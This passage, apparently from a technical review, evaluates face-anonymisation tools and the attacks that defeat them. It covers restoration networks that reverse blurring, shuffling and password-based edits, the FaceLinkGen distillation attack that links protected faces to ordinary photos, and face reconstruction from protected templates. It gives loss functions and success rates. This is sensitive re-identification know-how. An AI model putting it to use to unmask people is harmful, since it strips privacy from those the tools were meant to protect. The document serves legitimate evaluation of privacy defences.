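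This argument assumes that one identity code produces recognisably the same face from different photographs. *CIAGAN* does not establish this, because it tests whether the output resembles the chosen celebrity. An attacker who wants to link pictures needs two outputs with the same code to resemble each other. The closest measurement is the speech test by Srivastava and colleagues, in which an informed attacker almost always identified speakers who had permanent target voices. A designer could run the equivalent test on faces by comparing protected pictures only with each other.

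A reasonable compromise is to keep each person's substitute face the same within a recording and change it between recordings. Viewers can then follow someone through one recording, but they can't use the face to link that person across recordings.

### What the new faces are good for

Replacement is most clearly useful for training face detectors. Klomp and colleagues protected every face they could in the training part of WIDER FACE, a standard detection dataset. They trained a detector on the result and tested it on unaltered pictures. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the faces with fewer false alarms, up to a maximum of 100.

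| Faces in the training pictures | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0 |
| Replaced by DeepPrivacy | 88.3 |
| Replaced by CIAGAN | about 61 |
| Pixelated | about 18 |
| Blurred | about 16 |

Blurred and pixelated faces did so badly because the detector learned to look for blurred or pixelated boxes. CIAGAN's main problem was small faces, because its landmark program needs a face about 50 pixels wide. Where the program found no landmarks, the researchers had to black out the whole face.

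The small loss from training a detector on DeepPrivacy's faces may grow as detectors improve, since it was 1.6 points after a short training run and 2.7 after the full one. Klomp and colleagues suggest that DeepPrivacy's faces are less varied than real ones, so a detector trained on them misses more unusual faces.

DeepPrivacy is much less useful for studying expressions. None of its seven keypoints is on the mouth, so the generator gets almost no information about whether Ana is smiling. In the StyleGAN study, Face++ detected the same emotion as in the original in 60% of DeepPrivacy pictures and 52% of CIAGAN pictures. StyleGAN at level 0-0, which uses almost nothing from the real face, scored 51%, so CIAGAN preserved emotion hardly better than an unrelated face would.

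Celona and colleagues retrained DeepPrivacy with 68 landmarks instead of seven. The share of pictures in which an emotion classifier assigned the same emotion before and after protection rose from 53.29% to 72.40%, and to 75.00% when they also copied the original lighting and skin colour. The average FaceNet similarity to the original rose only from 0.19 to 0.21. However, FaceNet had not been trained on the protected pictures, and a recogniser that had been might learn to identify people from the extra landmarks, the shading or the skin colour.

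Leibl (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Approaches to Face De-Identification with Data Utility Preservation*, argues that a system should keep only the details its task requires. Training a detector requires only a generic human shape and texture, so copying the exact expression adds risk without benefit. Leibl built two systems. DetailedPrivacy keeps expression, pose and gaze but relies on detailed landmarks, and Leibl rates its protection as weaker than that of StablePrivacy, which doesn't use those landmarks and changes the face more drastically.

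For photographs on social media, the new face mainly has to look natural. Todt and colleagues showed 450 regular users portraits protected in 15 different ways. On a naturalness scale from 0 to 1, DeepPrivacy scored above the average of 0.57. But when participants rated whether they would use a method on social media, no score exceeded 0.45, even for unaltered pictures. The tight crop around each face may have put people off.

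### Do diffusion models do better?

StablePrivacy generates faces with a diffusion model. Leibl reports that it offers state-of-the-art protection against deep recognisers, and that face detectors trained on its images performed better than those trained on images from any other method compared. Other recent diffusion systems also produce convincing faces, but much of the evidence that they protect privacy comes from naive tests.

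Salar and colleagues, for example, compare FaceNet embeddings of the same picture before and after protection. They use 1,000 pictures from each dataset, each of a different person. This rules out a parrot attack, because the attacker needs at least one protected picture of a person for the gallery and another for the test.

*Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) uses three ready-made recognisers, none trained on protected pictures, to compare original and protected faces. Yang and colleagues test their system against three GAN-based and three diffusion-based systems on CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, two collections of high-quality portraits.

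Parrot tests are rare partly because designers favour FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, whose high resolution shows off a generator's realism. FFHQ has no identity labels, and Celona and colleagues note that CelebA-HQ does not mark which pictures show the same person either. But CelebA-HQ is a selection from CelebA, which does have identity labels, and the tests of DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN used those labels. The same test on a diffusion system would require protecting several CelebA pictures of each person and retraining a recogniser on the results.

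*HYDRO* (2026), which combines a diffusion model with another generator, comes closer to a test against an informed attacker. It trains a separate network for each system in its comparison, using pairs of clear and protected faces, to restore the original face. But a failed restoration would not rule out recognition, which needs much less information.

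## Can the original face be restored first and then recognised?

An attacker can often restore a protected face well enough for an ordinary recogniser to name it, as long as the protection altered the original face instead of discarding it. This attack, called reversal, has two stages. The attacker first runs a public collection of clear faces through the protection tool and trains a network *G* to turn each protected picture back into its original:

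$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(G_\theta(T(x_i)),\,x_i\big)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is a clear photograph, *T(x<sub>i</sub>)* is its protected version, and *d* measures how much two pictures differ. In the second stage, the attacker restores the target's protected picture *y* and picks the person *j* whose gallery photograph *g<sub>j</sub>* has the most similar embedding *e*:

$$\hat{\jmath}=\arg\max_j\ \cos\big(e(G_\theta(y)),\,e(g_j)\big)$$

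The attack needs names only in its second stage, when it compares the restored face with a gallery of candidates, so a clear photograph of each candidate is enough. Protecting the gallery as well lowers accuracy, because the restored face is closer to a clear photograph than to a protected one. Across 15 protections, Todt and colleagues identified an average of 49.2% of restored faces with a clear gallery and 27.1% with a protected one.

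### Undoing a shuffle, guessing behind a mask

A restoration network can work by inversion, which undoes the operation that the protection performed and can return the exact original. It can also work by reconstruction, which fills gaps using what faces are generally like and always leaves some error.

A fixed shuffle of blocks can be inverted. Suppose a picture has four blocks with brightnesses 8, 2, 6 and 5, and the tool outputs 6, 8, 5 and 2. That one pair gives away the whole order: the tool put the third block first, then the first, the fourth and the second. In matrix form, the inverse is a grid of zeros and ones that the attacker can apply to anybody's picture:

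$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&1\\1&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4\\3\\9\\7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\7\\4\\9\end{pmatrix}$$

Todt and colleagues shuffled 49 blocks, which can be arranged in about 6 × 10<sup>62</sup> ways. An attacker couldn't try them all, but doesn't need to, because the tool used the same order for every picture.

A black bar over the eyes cannot be inverted, because it turns every pair of eyes into the same black pixels. A restoration network can only infer the eyes from the rest of the face. If most people in the training set with similar skin, brows and jaw to the person in the photo have brown eyes, the network will draw brown eyes, even if the person's eyes are blue.

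The eyes that the network draws cannot add evidence about Ana. It computes them from the uncovered part of her face and from photographs of other people, so the data processing inequality applies again. Restoration helps only by putting the remaining evidence into a form that an ordinary recogniser can use.

### Fifteen protections and one simple network

Todt and colleagues used the 5,000 people with the most photographs in CelebA. They set aside 200 to supply faces for averaging, trained the restoration networks on 4,500, and tested them on the remaining 300. Random guessing would therefore be right 0.33% of the time. They trained a separate network of the same design for each protection.

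The network is an autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then expands it. Its convolutional layers compute each value from a small neighbourhood, which suits local damage such as blur. They cannot move a block from the chin to the forehead, so the network also has one linear layer in the middle, where every output can depend on every input.

Linear layers need a lot of memory. Connecting all 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224-pixel picture to one another would take almost 23 billion weights. The autoencoder therefore halves the picture's width and height twice before the linear layer.

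| Protection | What it does | Result of restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Block permutation, pixel relocation | Moves blocks or pixels in a fixed order | Nearly as recognisable as clear photographs |
| DP Snow | Turns half the pixels grey | Almost completely reversed |
| Fawkes | Adds faint changes that mislead recognisers | Highly reversible |
| Blur, pixelation, random noise, eye mask, DP Pix, k-RTIO | Averages, covers or overlays parts of the picture, or adds noise | At least partly reversed |
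| DP Samp | Redraws the picture from a sample of its pixels | Very slightly reversed |
| k-Same-Pixel, k-Same-Eigen | Averages the face with nine similar ones | 15% accuracy at most |
| DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN | Replaces the face with a generated one | 15% accuracy at most |

Eleven of the 15 methods were at least partly reversible, including three with formal privacy guarantees. The other four protected faces much better, but a 15% recognition rate would still be 45 times chance. Some of that recognition may come from hair and surroundings.

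The linear layer helped most with the shuffles. Without it, the network could not reverse the block permutation, and neither could Pix2Pix, the convolutional image-translation model that Hao and colleagues used to restore faces. The layer also helped with eye masks, pixelation, DP Pix and k-RTIO, which lays a semi-transparent image over the face.

Other attacks are built to reverse one particular protection. For DP Snow, a program can fill in each grey pixel from its neighbours. Against Gaussian blur, the general network did better than purpose-built deblurring programs, although Todt and colleagues had expected specialised tools to do better. They suggest this is because the network trained only on faces, while many deblurring tools are made for any photograph. When trained on synthetic faces, the network also worked fairly well on real ones.

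### When a restored face is worse than a covered one

Parrot recognition beat the autoencoder on eye masks, DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN and k-Same-Eigen, and even naive recognition came close to doing so. All four methods remove large parts of the face, so the autoencoder has little to invert and must make up much of what it restores. Todt and colleagues conclude that wrongly reconstructed information harms a recogniser more than missing information.

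Suppose a recogniser scores the lower face and the eyes separately and adds the scores. In a photograph of Ana with a bar over her eyes, the lower face scores 6 points as a match for Ana and 4 for Ben. The restoration network then replaces the bar with brown eyes. Ben has brown eyes and Ana doesn't, so the eyes score 4 points for Ben and 1 for Ana, and the recogniser wrongly chooses Ben by 8 to 7. A recogniser trained on masked faces would learn to ignore the bar and choose Ana.

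The same can happen with a replaced face. DeepPrivacy's generated nose and mouth contain almost no information about the original ones, so a network that tries to restore them can only guess. A parrot recogniser can learn to rely on the hair and the edge of the face instead. A low score for reversal therefore doesn't show that a protected picture is anonymous, and testers need to run both attacks.

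### Do natural-looking pictures have to be reversible?

Todt and colleagues compared reversibility with the naturalness ratings from their user survey. They scored reversibility by how much restoration raised accuracy above that of naive recognition, relative to the accuracy on clear photographs.

There was no general trade-off between naturalness and resistance to reversal. Fawkes looked the most natural and was highly reversible, but several other reversible methods looked unnatural. Among the methods with above-average naturalness, only DeepPrivacy had low reversibility, and the two k-Same methods came close. A designer may therefore be able to improve both qualities by choosing a different kind of protection. The comparison used one setting per method, so it does not show the effect of stronger blurring.

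The reversibility score doesn't measure how well a method protects people overall. If naive recognition already identified 60% of people and restoration raised this to 62%, the method would count as barely reversible even though most people could be identified without restoration.

In a smaller study, 98 people judged whether a protected face and a clear one showed the same person. Recognisers made the same judgement using a restored version of the protected face. The recognisers usually did slightly better, and did much better on shuffled blocks. People did better on DP Samp and DeepPrivacy, although both people and recognisers did badly on these. The study used only eight pairs of pictures per protection, so the small differences mean little.

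### GAN-Invert and ten newer protections

*GAN-Invert* (Kashyap and Ali, 2026) used a stronger restoration network and recovered far more from protections that leave much of the face in place. It attacked ten methods meant to hide identity while keeping the picture useful to other software. The attacker knows the protection method and runs it on public faces, but doesn't know the passwords, random seeds or distortion settings used for the target.

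The network is a conditional GAN, meaning that its generator starts from a given picture, here the protected one, instead of random numbers. The generator compresses the picture in stages and expands it again. Direct connections carry fine detail such as edges from each compression stage to the matching expansion stage. Training minimises a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal L_G=0.3\,\mathcal L_{\text{pixel}}+0.2\,\mathcal L_{\text{feature}}+0.4\,\mathcal L_{\text{attribute}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{adversarial}}$$

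The pixel term compares the restored picture with the original pixel by pixel. The feature term compares their ArcFace features, which rewards a restored face for having the right identity. The attribute term does the same for age, gender, race and expression. The adversarial term rewards patches that a discriminator classifies as real. Todt and colleagues trained their autoencoder using only a measure of visual similarity, and they acknowledge that an identity term might have suited the task better.

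Kashyap and Ali trained on 80% of the people in CelebA-HQ and tested on the rest. They matched the restored faces to different photographs of the same people in a gallery of 1,000, so guessing would score 0.1%. To compare the protections fairly, they adjusted each one so that software could still identify age, gender, race and emotion with about 89% accuracy. In the table, the embedding distance is how far the protection moved a face in ArcFace's embedding space, and PSNR measures how closely the restored pixels match the originals.

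| Method | What it does | ArcFace accuracy, protected (%) | ArcFace accuracy, restored (%) | PSNR (dB) | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO-Face C | Obscures the face, then adds useful features back | 22.3 | 94.5 | 27.8 | 0.30 |
| AVIH | Hides the picture with computed noise | 17.8 | 94.4 | 29.2 | 0.36 |
| VisualMixer | Shuffles pixels, mostly in smooth areas | 16.5 | 93.8 | 27.9 | 0.35 |
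| Identity Transformers | Changes the identity with a password | 20.4 | 91.9 | 27.5 | 0.32 |
| MinusFace | Subtracts a copy of the face | 20.8 | 91.2 | 26.1 | 0.26 |
| AMT-GAN | Adds make-up copied from another picture | 22.4 | 89.6 | 29.8 | 0.23 |
| Diff-Privacy | Redraws the face with a diffusion model | 20.1 | 82.2 | 30.2 | 0.26 |
| RiDDLE | Encrypts the latent code with a password | 18.8 | 80.0 | 27.4 | 0.41 |
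| CLIP2Protect | Adds make-up described in words | 19.5 | 78.4 | 27.6 | 0.39 |
| Disentangled De-ID | Changes only the identity part of the code | 18.1 | 74.9 | 26.9 | 0.48 |

Restoring the faces raised ArcFace's average accuracy from about 20% to 87%. This result might be inflated because ArcFace was also used to train the restoration network. But CosFace, a recogniser not used in training, was slightly more accurate on every protection method, averaging 88.8%. Enlarging the gallery to 5,000 people lowered accuracy by about 13%. The attack needs little computation, with training taking about five hours per method on one graphics processor.

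The results are especially bad for the password-based systems, RiDDLE and Identity Transformers. An attack trained on pictures protected with other passwords still restored most faces well enough to identify them.

PSNR converts the average squared pixel error to a logarithmic scale. The table's range of 26.1 to 30.2 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 13 down to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Kashyap and Ali class this as roughly moderate quality, with a recognisable face but visible flaws. Better image quality did not mean more accurate identification. MinusFace had the worst PSNR but 91.2% accuracy, while Diff-Privacy had the best PSNR but only 82.2% accuracy.

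The three methods with the largest embedding distances had the three lowest accuracies after restoration, which suggests that moving a face further from its original identity helps protect it. However, the distances are hard to reconcile with the accuracies on protected faces before restoration. On the usual definition, a distance of 0.23 means a cosine similarity of 0.77, far above the normal threshold for a match, yet ArcFace identified only 22.4% of those protected faces.

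### Must every useful picture be reversible?

Kashyap and Ali argue that their result is no accident. A protection that keeps a picture useful can distort it only so much, and they offer a proof that any such "bounded-distortion" method can be reversed with as small an error as one likes. The proof goes as follows:

1. Divide all possible face images into a finite number of small groups, each containing faces very similar to a representative *x<sub>i</sub>*.
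2. Because distortion is limited, similar faces have similar protected versions. Each group's protected pictures therefore also lie close together.
3. Define a lookup rule that answers every protected picture from group *i* with *x<sub>i</sub>*.
4. The true face belongs to the same group as *x<sub>i</sub>*, so the answer is nearly right.
5. A large enough neural network can imitate the lookup rule as closely as desired.

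The gap is in the third step, which assumes that no protected picture could have come from two groups. Suppose an image is a single pixel, and the protection turns brightnesses 4 and 6 both into 5. It has changed each by only 1. But a network that receives a 5 cannot know which it was, and whatever it answers will be off by at least 1 for one of them. The proof limits how far the protection can move faces and says nothing about whether it merges them. To rule out merging, it would need a condition in the opposite direction, for some constant *c* above zero:

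$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\ \ge\ c\,\|x-x'\|$$

This means that different faces *x* and *x′* must have measurably different protected versions. The experiments suggest that most faces did under the ten methods in the table. That evidence doesn't depend on the theorem, but it covers only those methods at the settings tested.

Kashyap and Ali also calculate that 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether someone wears glasses, reveal 95.5% of the information needed to identify a person in CelebA-HQ. This figure greatly overstates the conflict between usefulness and privacy. Forty attributes allow about a trillion combinations, but the dataset has only 30,000 pictures, so even attributes assigned by coin toss would give almost every picture its own combination and appear to identify everyone. The tasks in the experiment also required only four attributes.

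### The result does not extend to discarded faces

Unlike the ten methods, DeepPrivacy discards the original face. Two people with the same surroundings and keypoints would therefore give its generator identical inputs, and no restoration network could tell from the output which of them was in the original image, however well it was trained. k-Same also gives several people the same protected face by design.

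*GAN-Invert* reports that its network reached 93.6% on the methods Todt and colleagues had attacked, but this is poor evidence that anyone can restore faces erased by DeepPrivacy or CIAGAN. Kashyap and Ali report 88.3% for the older autoencoder on the same methods. If the original results hold, that figure cannot be an average over all 15 methods, because four scored 15% or less, and even perfect scores on the other eleven would give an average of only 77%. Kashyap and Ali give no breakdown by method, and they themselves describe DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN as secure against the older attack.

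The older autoencoder averaged 10.15% on the ten newer methods, about half what ArcFace scored on the protected pictures without restoration. It may have been badly trained for those methods.

*HYDRO* gives clearer evidence about systems that edit a real face. It used restoration networks to try to undo the edits, then tested whether five recognisers could match the results to the original people. The table gives the average percentage matched at thresholds that wrongly match one in 1,000 or one in 100,000 pairs of different people.

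| System | Matched, 1 in 1,000 | Matched, 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 100 | 97 |
| G2Face | 100 | 89 |
| FaceDancer | 99 | 87 |
| SimSwap | 97 | 79 |
| FIVA | 94 | 72 |
| RiDDLE | 47 | 17 |
| HYDRO without its noise step | 97 | 77 |
| HYDRO | 8 | 2 |

FaceDancer and SimSwap are face-swapping programs. The table shows that a swapped face can still retain enough of the original face to rebuild it, although Muştu and Ekenel (2025), in *Assessing the Use of Face Swapping Methods as Face Anonymizers in Videos*, concluded that such programs effectively hide identities. Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, suggest that editing systems leave a predictable pattern in their output, which a network can learn from enough examples.

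HYDRO's training goal could make its protection reversible. It rewards the system for making the new face's embedding point away from the original's, with the best score at a cosine similarity of −1. Suppose Ana's embedding is (6, 3, 2) and her protected face gives (−6, −3, −2). A naive test based on similarity would give this a perfect privacy score, but an attacker who knows the rule could recover the original embedding by flipping the signs. Real faces probably never reach that extreme, but the training pushes them towards it.

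To destroy such traces, HYDRO adds a little random noise to the edited face, and a diffusion model then cleans up the image. In one test with noise alone, the attack matched 4% of faces at the looser threshold, but the pictures looked poor. Cleaning them raised the match rate to 14%, and starting from stronger noise lowered it to between 8% and 10%. The study did not run this attack on DeepPrivacy or CIAGAN.

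### A convincing face may belong to someone else

A restoration network outputs a face for any input, even a fully blacked-out head, and a recogniser using the nearest-match rule would still match that face to a name. The restored face can look realistic without resembling the original person, because the adversarial term in training rewards realism regardless of identity.

Researchers who restore ordinary damaged photographs have the same problem. *HDRFace* (2026) reports that when the input has lost the details that identify someone, the true face remains ambiguous even with a strong generative model. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Face Super-Resolution with Identity Decoupling and Fitting*, found that existing methods tend to invent faces when they enlarge very small pictures. *IQPFR* (2025) warns that if restoration changes the face's identity, the result will mislead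 anyone who tries to recognise the person from it.

Standard quality scores don't measure whether a restored face keeps the person's identity. According to *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026), tuning a network for a higher PSNR can distort identity and make recognition worse. A small error in the distance between the eyes changes few pixels but may greatly affect recognition.

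In *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, Norman and Farid (2025) measured how much redrawing faces can harm recognition. ArcFace correctly picked a person out of a line-up of six similar faces 89.5% of the time. When the line-up faces were redrawn to look straight ahead, accuracy fell to 80.4% with one program and 43.4% with another. Redrawing helped only when it was limited to line-ups that a classifier had marked as ones ArcFace was likely to get wrong, which raised accuracy to 92.8%. These programs had not been trained on pairs made with a particular protection, so the losses don't contradict the high scores in *GAN-Invert*, but they do show what can happen when somebody runs a general-purpose enhancer on a protected picture.

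People have already used restored faces to try to identify someone outside the laboratory. In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Biometric Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) describe how social media users circulated an "AI-unmasked" image of a US federal agent involved in a fatal shooting, which contributed to a widespread misidentification.

A restored face is evidence of identity only to the extent that the same process has correctly identified people whose identities were known, under the same protection and with a similar gallery. *HDRFace* proposes generating several candidate faces and combining or choosing among them to get a better picture. For identification, it could be more useful to check whether the candidates match different people. If a recogniser matches ten restorations of one protected picture to six different people, the picture probably doesn't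 contain enough information to identify the person.

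## Can protected faces be linked to ordinary photographs of people the attacker never trained on?

Often they can. A recogniser can learn from about a thousand people how a protection tool changes faces, and then match a stranger's protected face to that stranger's ordinary photographs. Guo and colleagues' attack of this kind, FaceLinkGen, recovered identities from all seven protections they tested, though one protection still prevented matches for about half the people. Restoring the clear face first also works on strangers, but FaceLinkGen computes an embedding directly from the protected face.

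### A list of names or a measure of distance

The classifiers that McPherson and colleagues trained could identify only the 530 celebrities in their training data. To add a person, the attacker has to collect labelled pictures of them and retrain the classifier.

A matcher compares embeddings and has no fixed list of people to choose from. During training, names only determine which pictures should have similar embeddings, and the attacker can discard them afterwards. To search for someone new, the attacker adds one photograph of that person to the gallery. The ArcFace model that Hanisch and colleagues retrained on blurred faces worked this way, but its gallery contained protected pictures. Matching a protected face to a clear one is harder because the network has to produce similar embeddings for both kinds of picture of the same person.

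### How FaceLinkGen trains its matcher

The attack starts with two identical copies of an ArcFace recogniser. One copy, the teacher *t*, never changes. The attacker runs public photographs through the protection tool *P*, gives the teacher each clear image *x* and gives the other copy, the student *s*, its protected version. Training adjusts the student until its embedding points the same way as the teacher's, which makes this quantity small:

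$$\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}=1-\cos\big(s(P(x)),\,t(x)\big)$$

Distillation trains one network to copy another's outputs. For the templates that a phone sends to a recognition server, a distillation loss alone is enough to train the attack.

Protected photographs need more, because they keep the pose, lighting and expression of the original. These also affect the teacher's embedding a little, so the student could lower its loss by copying them, which would not help it find the same person in a different pose. Guo and colleagues therefore take two photographs of each person, *x*<sub>0</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub>, and compare both protected versions with both clear ones:

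$$\mathcal L_{\text{identity}}=1-\frac14\sum_{i=0}^{1}\sum_{j=0}^{1}\cos\big(s(P(x_i)),\,t(x_j)\big)$$

The loss is lowest when both protected pictures get the same embedding, pointing halfway between the teacher's two embeddings. That direction reflects what the two photographs have in common, which is mostly the person.

At search time the student also has to embed the clear photographs in the gallery, so it must not forget how to handle ordinary faces. A last term penalises it for drifting away from the teacher on clear images, and the full loss weights the two goals four to one:

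$$\mathcal L=0.8\,\mathcal L_{\text{identity}}+0.2\,\Big(1-\cos\big(s(x),\,t(x)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose the teacher's embeddings of two clear photographs of Ana are (6, 3, 2) and (2, 2, 1). The table shows made-up student embeddings of the protected versions.

| Protected photograph | Student's embedding | Similarity to (6, 3, 2) | Similarity to (2, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before training | (3, −2, 6) | 0.49 | 0.38 |
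| Second, before training | (2, −2, 1) | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| First, after training | (6, 2, 3) | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Second, after training | (2, 1, 2) | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The average similarity rises from 0.34 to 0.92, so the identity loss falls from 0.66 to 0.08. Before training, the student is a copy of the teacher and the last term is zero, so the full loss is 0.8 × 0.66, or 0.53. If training lowers the student's agreement with the teacher on clear photographs to 0.98, the full loss becomes 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.07. The full loss can't reach zero because the teacher's two embeddings of Ana differ slightly.

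### A search through 107,676 photographs

Guo and colleagues tested the matcher on four tools designed to block recognisers while keeping the person recognisable to humans. TIP-IM and Protego add computed noise to the photograph. WDP alters the photograph with a diffusion model. PerceptFace generates a face with a different identity that should still look like the same person to a human.

For each tool, they trained on two photographs of each of 1,024 people and tested on other people. Each of the 192 query photographs had one match in the gallery, a different photograph of the same person, among 107,484 unprotected distractors. In the one-sided test, either the query or its match was protected. The table gives Recall@1, for which random guessing would succeed about once in 108,000 tries.

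| Tool | One side protected: ordinary recogniser | One side: face restored first | One side: FaceLinkGen | Both sides protected: ordinary recogniser | Both sides: FaceLinkGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 0.031 | 0.969 | 0.896 | 0.255 | 0.885 |
| WDP | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.484 | 0.682 | 0.620 |
| PerceptFace | 0.036 | 0.255 | 0.823 | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Protego | 0.026 | 0.542 | 0.880 | 0.026 | 0.911 |

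Against WDP, the most resistant tool, an ordinary recogniser identified one of the 192 people and FaceLinkGen identified 93. FaceLinkGen's top five matches included the right photograph for 70% of the queries. Restoring the face before matching it worked better than FaceLinkGen only against TIP-IM, whose noise an ordinary denoising network can remove. FaceLinkGen also worked with far fewer training pairs.

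The test used 192 queries, so the WDP score could easily be seven percentage points too high or too low, and the order of the other three tools is uncertain. The test was also closed-set, meaning the database always contained another photograph of the person, which may not be true of a scraper's database.

Guo and colleagues kept the people in the attack's training data out of the test. But they started from an ArcFace network already trained on a large face collection, and they note that such collections often contain the same people. Some of the test subjects may therefore have been in ArcFace's original training data.

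### When two protected pictures match without an attack

When only one picture is protected with PerceptFace, an ordinary recogniser finds the match only 3.6% of the time (Recall@1), but when both are protected, it finds the match 91.7% of the time.

Part of the reason is the makeup of the gallery. Guo and colleagues found that every tool except Protego moved its faces into a region of the embedding space separate from unprotected faces. A protected query then has to be distinguished mainly from the other protected pictures in the gallery, and there were only 192 of them. If many more people used the same tool, that region would be more crowded and matching would probably be harder.

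Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because a random choice among 192 pictures would be right only 0.5% of the time. Several of the tools also change a given person's face the same way each time, which gives the person a stable pseudonym, much like the permanent substitute faces an operator could assign with CIAGAN. TIP-IM's faces also formed a separate cluster, but the ordinary recogniser matched only 25.5% of them, perhaps because TIP-IM's noise gives a person a less consistent new identity.

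An attacker comparing two protected pictures may therefore need no training. Against WDP, training slightly lowered the score. The match alone doesn't reveal a name, but one of the pictures may come from an account that shows the person's name.

### Drawing a face from a protected template

A protected template is supposed to hide a customer's face from a bank's server. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained a student model on templates from 30,000 people and passed the student's embeddings to Arc2Face, a diffusion model that generates a face from an embedding alone. Random starting noise determines the pose and expression, so the result resembles a new photograph of the same person.

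Guo and colleagues attacked PartialFace and MinusFace, which remove most of what people see in a face, and DecoyFace, a 2026 design. DecoyFace instead replaces the information useful for reconstruction with another person's, so a network used to restore the original face produces the decoy. DecoyFace had no public code available, so they attacked their own reproduction, whose measurements came close to the published ones.

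The table shows how often, in per cent, commercial face-verification services accepted the drawn face as the same person. The "invented people" are 200 computer-generated faces.

| Template | Same photograph, Face++ | Same photograph, Amazon | Different photograph, Amazon | Invented people, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartialFace | 99.4 | 99.6 | 89.0 | 100 |
| MinusFace | 98.0 | 99.4 | 78.4 | 98.5 |
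| DecoyFace | 81.0 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 41.5 |
| None (embedding of the clear face) | – | – | 92.6 | – |

The column for different photographs reports the hardest test with real people, because a face generated from one photograph may share incidental features with that photograph. Arc2Face produced an accepted picture only 92.6% of the time even from a clear face's embedding, so some of the failures come from the image generation step. PartialFace's protection lowered the attacker's success rate by less than four percentage points.

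DecoyFace did much better, but it still failed to hide the customer's face in about two cases out of five. A well-tuned restoration network, which also defeated the other two designs, recovered almost only decoys from it. DecoyFace had to leave enough identity information in the template for the bank's recogniser to work, and the student learned to use that information and ignore the decoy.

The invented faces are the cleanest test on strangers, since no recogniser can have trained on other photographs of people who don't exist. But they can only be compared with the picture that produced the template, which is easier than matching a different photograph of the same person.

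Face++ and Amazon, rather than people, compared the drawn faces with the originals. The server's operator could also infer a customer's gender and approximate age without drawing a face. A small network added to the student identified gender correctly for 89% to 93% of the templates, compared with 94% for clear photographs, and its age estimates were off by five or six years on average.

### Must a machine be able to recognise whatever friends can?

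Guo and colleagues think these failures have a common cause. Their argument about photographs that friends should still recognise can be set out in four premises:

1. A protected photograph that friends recognise must contain cues to the person's identity.
2. In natural faces, the cues that people use and the cues that recognisers use are strongly correlated.
3. A network can therefore learn to turn the cues that people use into an ordinary face embedding.
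4. Attackers can make the training pairs, because a tool for the public has to be public.

If all four hold, no such tool can keep a photograph from being linked for long.

The first premise is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish how much identity information has to remain. Friends may be choosing among 100 acquaintances, which takes less than seven bits of information, and a familiar kitchen or an account name may provide some of those bits. Picking one photograph out of 107,676 takes almost 17 bits. A picture could in principle contain enough information for friends to recognize someone but too little for a search engine to find a match. The tested tools evidently leave enough for a search engine in many of their pictures, but a future tool might leave less.

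The second premise is that the cues people use to recognise a face are enough to recover its embedding. Most of the support for this is for the reverse. Arc2Face shows that a recogniser's embedding contains enough information to generate a face people would recognise. TIP-IM and Protego can't test the premise, because their kind of noise disrupts the recogniser while leaving the cues it normally uses in the picture.

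PerceptFace comes closer to a test because it replaces the identity that recognisers measure, and FaceLinkGen still linked 82.3% of its faces. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the student learned from what human viewers see. But PerceptFace also appears to change each person's identity consistently, so the student may have learned to reverse that change, as a restoration network reverses a fixed shuffle. Attacking a version that picks a new identity at random for every photograph would test this. If the attack still worked, the student would have to be using something the tool had left unchanged.

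The friends are good evidence for the third premise. If they can recognise Ana from the pixels alone, then some process can extract her identity from those pixels, and nothing obvious prevents a network from learning to do the same. This doesn't show how many examples the network would need, but about a thousand people were enough for these four tools.

The fourth premise fails if the tool depends on a secret. Guo and colleagues suggest a tool that posts a different face publicly and lets only trusted viewers restore the original. Strangers would then not see a picture that looks like Ana, so the first premise would not hold for the public version either.

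They concede that their evidence does not prove the two goals incompatible, though they think it likely. The argument is stronger for templates without a secret key, where it requires no assumptions about how people recognise each other. Such a template has to support face matching, so it must contain roughly the same information as an embedding, and Arc2Face can generate a face from that.

### Fawkes and the photographs already online

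The longest-running dispute about such tools concerns Fawkes, which protects the photographs in the gallery instead of the picture to be identified. Ana alters, or "cloaks", the photographs she posts. A company scrapes them and labels them with her name. When a street camera later photographs her unaltered face, the company's recogniser should fail to match it to the cloaked photographs.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, compute the cloak *δ* by choosing a photograph *x<sub>T</sub>* of somebody whose face is very different from Ana's and solving

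$$\min_{\delta}\ \big\|e(x_T)-e(x+\delta)\big\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,\,x+\delta)<\rho$$

Here *e* gives the embedding, *d* measures the visible difference and *ρ* limits that difference to a level people barely notice. The cloaked photographs get embeddings close to the other person's. The embedding of Ana's real face is then far from everything labelled "Ana", and the recogniser names whoever is closest. This requires other people's embeddings to be near that of Ana's real face. The cloak worked 68% of the time when the recogniser knew only two people, compared with over 99% when it knew more than six.

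Shan and colleagues reported at least 95% protection however the company trained its recogniser. They also uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one team member to three commercial services, then tested the services with 32 uncloaked ones. Ordinary cloaks stopped every match on Microsoft's Azure, 34% of matches on Amazon's service and none on Face++. Cloaks computed with a network hardened against small changes stopped every match on all three.

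*LowKey* (2021), which introduced a rival cloak, criticises this test for using a gallery of only 50 images. It also objects that Fawkes assumes companies train a model on each person's pictures. Large systems often just search for the nearest embedding, and an investigator may look through the top 50 matches.

### Why a cloak has to work for years

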